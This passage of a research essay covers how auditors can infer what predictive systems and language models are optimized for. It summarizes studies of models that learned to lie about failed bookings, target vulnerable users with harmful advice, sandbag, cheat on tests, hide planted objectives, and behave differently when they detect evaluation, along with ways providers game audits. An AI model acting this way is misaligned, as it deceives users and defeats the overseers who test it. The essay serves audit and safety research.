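The history of X's subscriber boost looks more promising at first. X's code included the boost in 2023. In July 2024 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that the blue checkmark was deceptive, because it suggests X has verified an account when the user has only paid for the mark. By the 2025 release, the boost was no longer active. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over the checkmark.

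This sequence is still weak evidence that legal risk changed the feed. The Commission objected to the checkmark's design, not its effect on ranking, and X had rebuilt the whole feed by then. The evidence is also code rather than measurements of how many people saw subscribers' posts. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. At that rate, comparing the month before a ruling with the month after could span dozens of unrelated changes.

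Comparing places with different laws would help estimate how a ruling affects a feed. The European consumer organization BEUC argues that platforms may have to label posts as advertisements if a subscription boosts them. Suppose regulators ruled this way, and subscribers' share of X's feed then fell from 40% to 30% in the EU and from 40% to 36% elsewhere. Ordinary updates would probably explain the four-point fall outside the EU, leaving six points as the estimated effect of the ruling. This estimate would be too low if X had applied part of its response to the ruling worldwide, and wrong if X was testing an unrelated change only in Europe.

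### What data researchers can get

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that many audits of YouTube relied on data requests that its programming interface no longer supports. Browser extensions don't depend on the platform's cooperation, but they collect data only from people who run them. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on the other participants' own reports of which feed they used.

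The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets vetted researchers request non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or minors. The law doesn't specifically mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that rules out a request for code. The platforms must also describe the main factors in their recommendations in plain language and offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling users, which gives auditors a second feed for comparison.

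Researchers who have a right to the data may still not get it. The Commission's fine against X was partly for failing to give researchers proper access. A request must also concern a systemic risk, so researchers who only want to know what a feed optimizes would have to explain how the answer relates to such a risk.

Audience response is the easiest of the three objectives to test with what researchers already have. They can recruit volunteers, compare two feeds and ask people what they wanted to see. To learn which responses the platform values most, they would need its real weights and the results of the A/B tests it uses to choose between versions.

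Accuracy is harder to test from outside, because a calibration check needs the model's predicted probabilities, which only the platform has. A researcher who obtained those probabilities and the final ranking could also see where the ranking differs from the predictions, for example where a subscriber's post appears above others with higher scores.

Researchers can see some of the results of exposure management but rarely the reason for it. X's code includes filters for violent and adult posts and a system that keeps advertisements away from sensitive material. These may be meant to protect users, advertisers or the company, and the code would be the same in each case. Records of when X tightened a filter, and the instructions its staff received, would help to show the purpose.

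## Tests on AI systems whose objective is known

Auditors who infer the aim of a bookmaker or a platform rarely find out whether they were right. With language models, researchers can test such inferences because they choose the objective themselves. They can train a model for a particular reward and check whether its outputs reveal that reward, or hide an objective in a model and count how often investigators find it.

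A method that hasn't passed a test on systems whose objective is known may only look reliable. An auditor who called every model an approval-seeker would be right about every model trained on approval. Only a test that included models trained for something else would reveal the mistake.

### Rewarding sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two sales pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with election statements and simulated voters, and with social media posts about news stories.

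The comparison model was the same model before training, so a win rate of 50% would mean no gain from training. GPT-4o judged whether each message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate against untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
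| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to be truthful. In the sixth, Llama's posts became slightly more popular and less deceptive, so the same kind of reward doesn't affect every model's outputs in the same way.

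Most of the changes are small. El and Zou describe Qwen's change on social media as a 188.6% increase, which is 3.1 percentage points. With one message for each of the 1,024 test items, that is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Llama's increase on the sales task is about three extra pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. An auditor would need about 36,000 pitches from each version to detect a difference of that size with 80% power.

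The paper's abstract overstates the trade-off in sales by combining a 6.3% gain from one training method with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from the other. The first method raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

Without the untrained versions for comparison, an outsider could easily misjudge which model was trained for engagement. Llama's posts contained disinformation more often before any training than Qwen's did after training, so someone who compared those two models would probably pick Llama.

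The simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones in the one case the researchers checked. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result.

### Rewarding thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI later used in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the trained versions with the original.

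In one task, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from traveling. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model still learned to steer users away from booking.

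The hardest case for an auditor was a set of therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to encourage those users in habits such as drug use while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It then scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before this training.

A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of the targeted users. A paired-audience test could find the behavior with far fewer conversations, but only if the auditor varied how dependent the user seemed. Varying the user's opinion instead, as most sycophancy tests do, might miss it.

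The model's written reasoning was no better guide to its reward. Williams and colleagues rewarded the model only for good ratings, but when they had it reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An auditor who trusted that reasoning would conclude that the model was trying to help.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search the news and forecast events accurately. They rewarded it according to the Brier score, with a penalty for badly formatted answers. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so they added up the squared errors across each question's outcomes, which gives a score between 0 and 2.

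On 230 events, the trained model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model. The Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. On a second set of questions, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%, and the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

Most of the gain came from stating better probabilities rather than finding better evidence. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Giving the same model the trained version's articles instead of the untrained version's improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

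In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes several forecasts for each question, and training reinforces those that score better than the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can distort the forecasts even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose that the evidence supports a 20% chance, and the model's forecasts are all close to 20%. A small change in the forecast then affects the Brier penalty four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so the case in which the event happens has only a quarter of its proper weight. With a large group of forecasts, training pushes the model toward

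(0.2/4) / (0.2/4 + 0.8) = 0.059

or about 6% instead of 20%. When Ye and colleagues tested the standard version, the model's probabilities became too extreme, while its top choices were right about as often as before. An auditor who saw such forecasts might suspect exaggeration for publicity, as with the economists at independent firms, although the developers had rewarded accuracy.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the model GPT-OSS-120B on five different proper scoring rules, using the same questions and settings each time. Perfectly trained forecasters with the same information would give identical forecasts under all five, but the actual models differed on 965 new questions:

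| Training reward | Average calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 11.0 points | 0.186 |
| Logarithmic score | 4.3 points | 0.165 |
| Brier score | 5.7 points | 0.165 |
| Rule that emphasizes forecasts near 50% | 9.5 points | 0.173 |

Training stops before the model becomes a perfect forecaster, so its outputs can carry traces of a reward that, in theory, they could not reveal. These traces are probably too faint to identify the reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but it beat the model trained on the logarithmic score by only 0.0005. Turtel and colleagues trained most of the models only once, and when they repeated the training for these two, the small differences in performance depended on the random starting point.

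These experiments cover audience response and accuracy, but none rewarded a model for limiting its exposure to blame or liability. They therefore can't show what signs of that objective would appear in a model's outputs.

### Blind audits of hidden objectives

Auditors have to infer the objective from the outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) demonstrates inverse reinforcement learning on a very simple case, in which a model completes short sentences with toxic or non-toxic adjectives. The researchers already knew which distinction mattered, but investigators in a blind audit have to think of the objective before they can test for it.

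In Anthropic's 2025 study of hidden objectives, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams uncovered the aim. Four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably. If the teams were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would be 19% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

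To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each one by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

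The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows how its success rate changed with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | Ordinary chat | 30.9% |
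| Many varied openings that the model must continue as its own reply | Control over the start of a reply | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | Text input without the usual chat format | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Text input without the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | Model internals | 22.3% |

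The three best tools used only outputs, but they required more control over the input than a public chatbot normally gives. They also relied on a second model to write many different prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Having the model continue texts worked in about 85% of investigations of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% for models trained on conversations. The hardest group was the models trained on conversations that also had the stronger training against confession. For that group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

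Some behaviors were also much easier to find than others. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. When it had the summaries from the testing program, it relied on them instead of exploring for itself, so it identified deference more often, in 41 investigations, and concern for animal welfare less often, in 37.

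One planted behavior closely resembles a forecast tailored to its audience. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and the tools for examining the model's internals didn't help. When another tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies. It then found the behavior in 29 of 32 investigations of models with the weaker training against confession.

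### What access to the model's internals adds

Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes provided clues. One planted behavior was skepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the user discussed specific laws. In one version of that model, using ordinary chat, the agent found the behavior in one of 16 investigations. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognizable topics raised this to eight, and a tool that describes the activity in words raised it to 14. Two of the output-only tools reached 15 each.

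An investigating agent can find a useful clue and misread it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. Its internal activity contained features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Changing a model's internal activity to make it more honest could also mislead the agent, because this often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have.

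The tool in *Introspection Adapters* uses access to the weights differently. Its developers made hundreds of copies of a model, trained a known behavior into each, and trained a small add-on that made the copies describe their behaviors. With this add-on, the same kind of agent succeeded in 59% of its investigations of the AuditBench models. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best output-only tool, so the add-on's advantage may be very small.

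The add-on also works less well on behaviors that were already in the model when the add-on was trained. Models with the add-on described two planted behaviors in 22% and 26% of responses when the developers had planted them after training the add-on, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviors were already in the model used to train it. An auditor of an ordinary chatbot would often face the second situation, because there may be no earlier version without the behavior.

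Training a model further can reveal differences that prompting can't. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) created five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by omitting safety warnings, but only when told in the prompt that nobody would review its response. The other always behaved well. Ten prompting methods for provoking the misbehavior worked about equally often on both models.

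The researchers then trained both models on obvious examples of the behavior but allowed only 5% of the weights to change. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behavior learned to show it more widely than its partner did. The number of weights allowed to change has to be right, because both models learn the behavior if it is too high and neither does if it is too low. An auditor also has to guess which behavior to test for.

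Training data would probably be the most direct evidence of a planted objective, and some tools that use only a model's outputs may have worked by recovering part of that data. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may write similar documents when an auditor gives it raw text to continue. This method might not work on a forecaster whose developers rewarded it according to a score but never described that score in its training data.

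### False alarms

Most of these success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. In AuditBench, the agent was told that there was a planted behavior to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. The Anthropic study had no harmless models for comparison either.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners received five models and had to say which were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability by underperforming on tests. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless. After 160 person-hours with the models' outputs and internals, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

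The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. In the end, the investigators classified two of the five models correctly, still slightly worse than guessing. The other team had designed the models to be confusing, so a model whose developers weren't trying to fool anyone might be easier to classify. Five models are also too few to give a reliable error rate.

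*Introspection Adapters* gives a rough false-alarm rate for its method. With the add-on, the two sandbagging models from the same study described something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses. AuditBench models that didn't sandbag gave such descriptions in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single such response would raise the probability that the model giving it was sandbagging from 10% to only 19%.

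### Planted objectives and ordinary ones

Training an objective into a model can change it in other ways, which can make an audit easier or harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 models from an earlier study. The models used hidden rules to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training had damaged their ordinary conversation and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. Some had learned to answer only yes or no, so they gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one.

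Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method that kept the same hidden rules. One tool for reading a model's internals worked better the more the model's general abilities recovered. In a separate set of 19 models, the tool's performance also correlated with how much general knowledge each model had kept (0.76). A poor result may therefore come from damage to the model rather than a fault in the tool.

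Other side effects make planted behaviors easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and recognizable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an aim that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that work on planted behaviors would work as well on natural ones.

Some evidence comes from behavior that nobody planted. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. It showed no sign of this on the test prompts that Kane and colleagues used, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights in an add-on to the model, false claims reached 64% of their level when the whole add-on was trained. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search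 had not found in this model, the figure was 0%. The false claims are a single habit, though, and the test doesn't reveal what reward produced it.

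## How to audit a predictive system from its outputs

Outside such experiments, an auditor doesn't know the forecaster's objective in advance. An invented example shows how an audit might proceed.

A forecasting service publishes the probability that the home team will win each soccer match. Before each match, an auditor asks the service's readers to estimate the same probability, and afterwards records the result. In matches where many readers support the home team, it wins 58% of the time. Readers put its chance at 66% on average, and the service publishes 62%. The published forecast is therefore (62 − 58)/(66 − 58), or half, of the way from the actual win rate to the readers' average estimate. All figures for this service, here and below, are made up.

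### Choosing matches on which the objectives disagree

The auditor begins by writing down what each objective would lead the service to publish. A service that optimizes accuracy would publish 58%, whatever readers believe. One that seeks readers' approval would publish a figure between 58% and 66%, and would raise it if readers became more optimistic. One that manages its exposure would choose its forecast according to which errors harm it most. If supporters complain most when their club wins after a low forecast, this service would also publish more than 58%.

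An honest mistake could produce the same number, for example if the service's model overrates rich clubs, which tend to have many supporters. The auditor needs a comparison group of matches in which the home club is just as rich and successful but few readers support it. Suppose the readers' average belief, the forecasts and the share of home wins in these matches are all 58%. This comparison is a placebo test, because a service that overrates rich clubs in general would have overestimated their chances here too.

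If only one match in ten had a popular home team, the average error in a random sample would be 0.4 points instead of 4, and the auditor would need about 100 times as many matches to detect it. To select matches with popular home teams, the auditor has to use something other than the forecasts, such as a survey of which clubs readers supported last season. The highest forecasts include many that are too high by chance, so sampling them would make even an unbiased service appear to exaggerate.

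### Fixing the plan in advance

Detecting a four-point error in one group with 80% power takes about 1,200 matches, by the sample-size formula used earlier for bets. Comparing two groups doubles the number needed in each, because both averages are uncertain. The auditor therefore needs 2,400 matches with popular home teams and 2,400 for comparison. A league of 20 clubs plays 380 matches a season, so the auditor has to follow many leagues or wait for years.

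The plan should also specify when the auditor will test the data. Someone who tests after each fifth of the matches, and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers an alternative for audits whose design changes along the way, with error guarantees that hold no matter when the auditor stops. Its experiments mostly used automated auditors.

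Committing to a test in advance can prevent researchers from headlining a more favorable result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in 20 different ways. They froze their forecasts before looking at the results, and registered the hypothesis that these would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The new method did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, so the hypothesis failed. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the paper treats that result as descriptive, not as a test.

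The auditor then saves each forecast at a set time, say one hour before the match, because the service could later change or delete it. Readers should answer the survey before they see the forecast. If seeing it lowered their average belief from 66% to 64%, the service would appear to have moved its forecast two-thirds of the way toward their belief instead of half.

Testing the procedure on forecasters with known flaws also helps. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded trial of this kind, in which GPT-6 Astra could query medical prediction models but not inspect them. The researchers made sure that models with planted flaws answered every query in the same form as clean ones, and logged all queries to catch attempts to inspect the models. For the soccer service, the auditor could add a known lean to another forecaster's probabilities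 and check that the analysis recovers it.

### Estimating how far the service has moved

Let w be the fraction of the distance from the true probability to the readers' belief that the service has moved. The auditor can't see the true probability of any one match, but the outcomes reveal it on average. With a home win counted as 100 and any other result as 0, the auditor fits the line

outcome − forecast = a + b × gap + error

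where the gap is readers' average belief minus the average forecast in the match's group. The constant a absorbs any error common to both groups. If the service moves a fraction w of the way, b equals −w/(1 − w), which means that

w = −b/(1 − b)

In the comparison group, both the average error and the gap are 0. In the popular group, outcomes fall 4 points short of the forecasts and the gap is 4 points. The slope is therefore −1, and w is 0.5. (The formula fails if the service publishes exactly what readers believe, because there is then no gap.)

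With 2,400 matches in each group, the standard error of b is about 0.36. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from −1.70 to −0.30, which puts w between 0.23 and 0.63. The auditor can be fairly sure that the forecasts lean toward the readers' beliefs, but can't tell whether they go a quarter of the way or well over half. The interval should be wider if errors about the same club tend to recur, because the auditor then learns less from 100 matches involving one club than from 100 involving different clubs.

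Using a separate gap for each match can hide the effect. When a forecast is too high by chance, both the outcome minus the forecast and the belief minus the forecast are too low, which pushes the slope upward. In this example, random forecasting errors with a standard deviation of only two points would raise the slope from −1 to 0, and the service would look unbiased. Averaging the gaps within groups avoids this, as long as the random errors are unrelated to which group a match is in.

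### How missing information could fake the result

Suppose that popular clubs play more midweek cup matches, so injuries leave them without a key player in half of their league matches. In those matches, their chance of winning falls from 62% to 54%. One service has no injury data and publishes its honest estimate of 62% every time. Another has the injury data but shifts its forecasts halfway toward the estimates of its readers, who ignore injuries.

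| | Full strength | Key player missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home wins | 62% | 54% | 58% |
| Readers' belief | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Forecast without injury data | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Forecast that moves halfway | 64% | 60% | 62% |

The averages are identical, so the regression gives w = 0.5 for both services. Collecting more matches would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong answer about one of them. An auditor who recorded injuries could tell the two apart, because the honest service's errors average zero when the home team is at full strength. The comparison group doesn't help, since its clubs play fewer cup matches.

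No auditor can record everything that affects a match, but an auditor can compare the system with another forecaster that has the same public information and a different audience, such as a bookmaker abroad. If that forecaster also gives these clubs 62%, information missing from the auditor's records becomes a more likely explanation, though the two forecasters may also be copying each other.

### Watching for changes without news

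An auditor can learn from how forecasts change before a match, whatever the result. Suppose a television series about a club raises readers' belief in its next win from 66% to 70%, while nothing happens that affects its chances. A service that sets its forecast halfway between its own estimate and readers' belief would raise it from 62% to 64%. A service that forecasts 62% because it lacks injury data would stay at 62%, since its error doesn't depend on what readers believe.

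The auditor has to define "news" before looking at the changes, for example as any report about injuries, team selection or the weather. Weeks without a television series serve as the placebo, because if forecasts also rise by two points in those weeks, the series doesn't explain the rise. A system that responds to readers' beliefs may still be optimizing accuracy if those beliefs help predict outcomes, as a user's opinion sometimes does for a language model. The auditor can test whether past changes in belief improved predictions, though changes caused by a television series probably did not.

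### Separating approval from exposure

Forecasts for the popular matches can't show whether the service is optimized to please supporters or to avoid their complaints, because supporters' hopes and the risk of complaints rise together. The auditor needs a case in which the penalty for an error changes but readers' beliefs don't.

Suppose that for some matches the service promises subscribers a credit if the home team wins, and that the credit is larger the lower the chance it published. A higher forecast now reduces what it might have to pay. If the credit gives it as strong a reason to raise the forecast as the supporters do, a service with only one aim would publish these figures:

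| Aim | Readers lean, no credit | Credit, no lean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Audience response | 62% | 58% | 62% |
| Exposure management | 58% | 62% | 62% |

An auditor who saw only matches with both a lean and a credit could not distinguish approval-seeking from exposure management, so the audit also includes a match with a credit but no lean. A real service might respond to both the lean and the credit, since a company that likes to please readers also wants to avoid paying them. The two middle columns measure these responses separately, so the auditor doesn't have to assume a single motive.

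This test works only if the credit doesn't reveal anything about the match. If the service offers the credit when it expects a home win, a high forecast for the home team would be accurate. For a bookmaker, the potential loss on each team takes the place of the credit.

### Comparing audiences on the same match

If the service tailors its forecasts, the auditor can open pairs of accounts, register one account in each pair as a home supporter and the other as an away supporter, and request the same forecast from both in the same minute. Suppose the home supporter sees a figure 4 points higher on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points across matches. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is half a point. This comparison needs far fewer matches than the regression because random variation in match results doesn't affect it.

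Pairs of identical accounts serve as a control, because a service may show different figures at random while it tests a new model. Comparing accounts can also miss a bias that affects all of them equally. If a service shows everyone 62%, the accounts will match even if it chose that number to please the majority.

### What each kind of data can establish

Each row of the table adds to the data in the rows above it.

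| Data available | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether forecasts contradict each other, avoid certain numbers or agree too closely with other forecasts | Whether they are right |
| Outcomes | Whether forecasts are calibrated, and for which clubs they are wrong | Whether the errors come from a motive or a poor model |
| Audience response (beliefs, bets or clicks) | How far errors and changes follow the audience | Whether the service and its readers share a mistake; whether it seeks approval or avoids blame |
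| Customer-level outputs | Whether different customers get different forecasts for the same match | Why they do; whether a forecast shown to everyone is slanted |
| Internal records (private estimates, liabilities, training rewards, instructions) | Whether the service published what it believed, and what it rewarded or tried to avoid | Whether the records are complete, and what managers intended but didn't write down |

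More detailed data help with some questions more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the information they received. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and larger auditing networks improved the estimates much more than access to the classifier's internals did. The soccer service's lean is also a difference between averages, so an auditor measuring it would probably gain more from extra matches than from access to the model.

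Another task was to detect whether a provider had replaced its model's real answer with the answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. With the classifier's raw score, they ranked a false answer above a real one about 58% of the time on average, up from 50%, and two of the three internal layers raised this further. A published probability carries the same information as the raw score, so it helps an auditor detect a substitution, but only a little. The classifiers in both tasks were small and used invented data with only five inputs.

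Internal access can also give false confidence. In the same paper, networks with full access to a language model's internal layers were trained to detect one type of lie. They ranked a lie of that type above an honest answer 99% of the time, but did so 67% of the time for types of lie they hadn't seen in training.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about legal AI, argues that failure rates measured from outputs alone are lower bounds, because an evaluation can confirm only the failures visible in those outputs. That is reasonable for errors an auditor can verify individually, such as an invented court case. But an estimated lean can be too high or too low, as the injury example shows.

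### When the system detects the audit

A service that knows who the auditor is can give the auditor honest forecasts and everyone else slanted ones. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists this among the known ways to game an audit, along with presenting a biased sample as evidence of fairness. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyzes the worst case, in which the platform recognizes every audit query and sees them all before it answers any.

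A language model that recognizes a test may change its behavior even if its developer never instructed it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, and each company's newest model did best.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some recent models bring up, on their own, the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning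 that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. But Anthropic said little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

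The effect of testing on a model's behavior may depend on whether the model knows what the test is measuring. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially, and a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction. In a small, tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. The two results don't clearly conflict, because the added line also hints at the test's purpose. An auditor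 should therefore keep the hypothesis secret, for instance by sealing the registered plan with a third party until the data are in.

Auditing ordinary published outputs reduces the risk that a system will behave differently for the auditor, because the auditor doesn't have to ask it for anything. The soccer service publishes the same 62% forecast for all its readers, so it can't show the auditor a better number without showing it to them too. Chatbot conversations from real use offer a similar advantage. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from each kind of traditional test as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use.

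The problem remains partly because of that 5.4%. Many of the mislabeled conversations came from users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork, so a model that behaves differently when it labels a conversation as a test would sometimes do so with ordinary users. A forecaster that knows outsiders score its public record could also publish accurate probabilities for famous matches, which people check, and slant the rest.

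Ordinary outputs are also hard to get when they are private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't obtain evidence from real use of its models. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues had new models answer users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates of how often the models misbehaved in real use were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private conversations.

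An auditor who has to request forecasts can check whether they match the ones other people receive. Suppose that the soccer service alters 50 of the 1,000 forecasts it sends to the auditor, who has copies of 40 of the originals saved by ordinary subscribers. If the service doesn't know which 40, a formula in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the chance that at least one altered forecast is among them:

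1 − (1 − 50/1,000)⁴⁰ = 0.87

With only ten copies, the chance falls to 40%. The service must also have no reason to suspect the subscribers, because if it recognized their accounts, it could send them the same altered forecasts.
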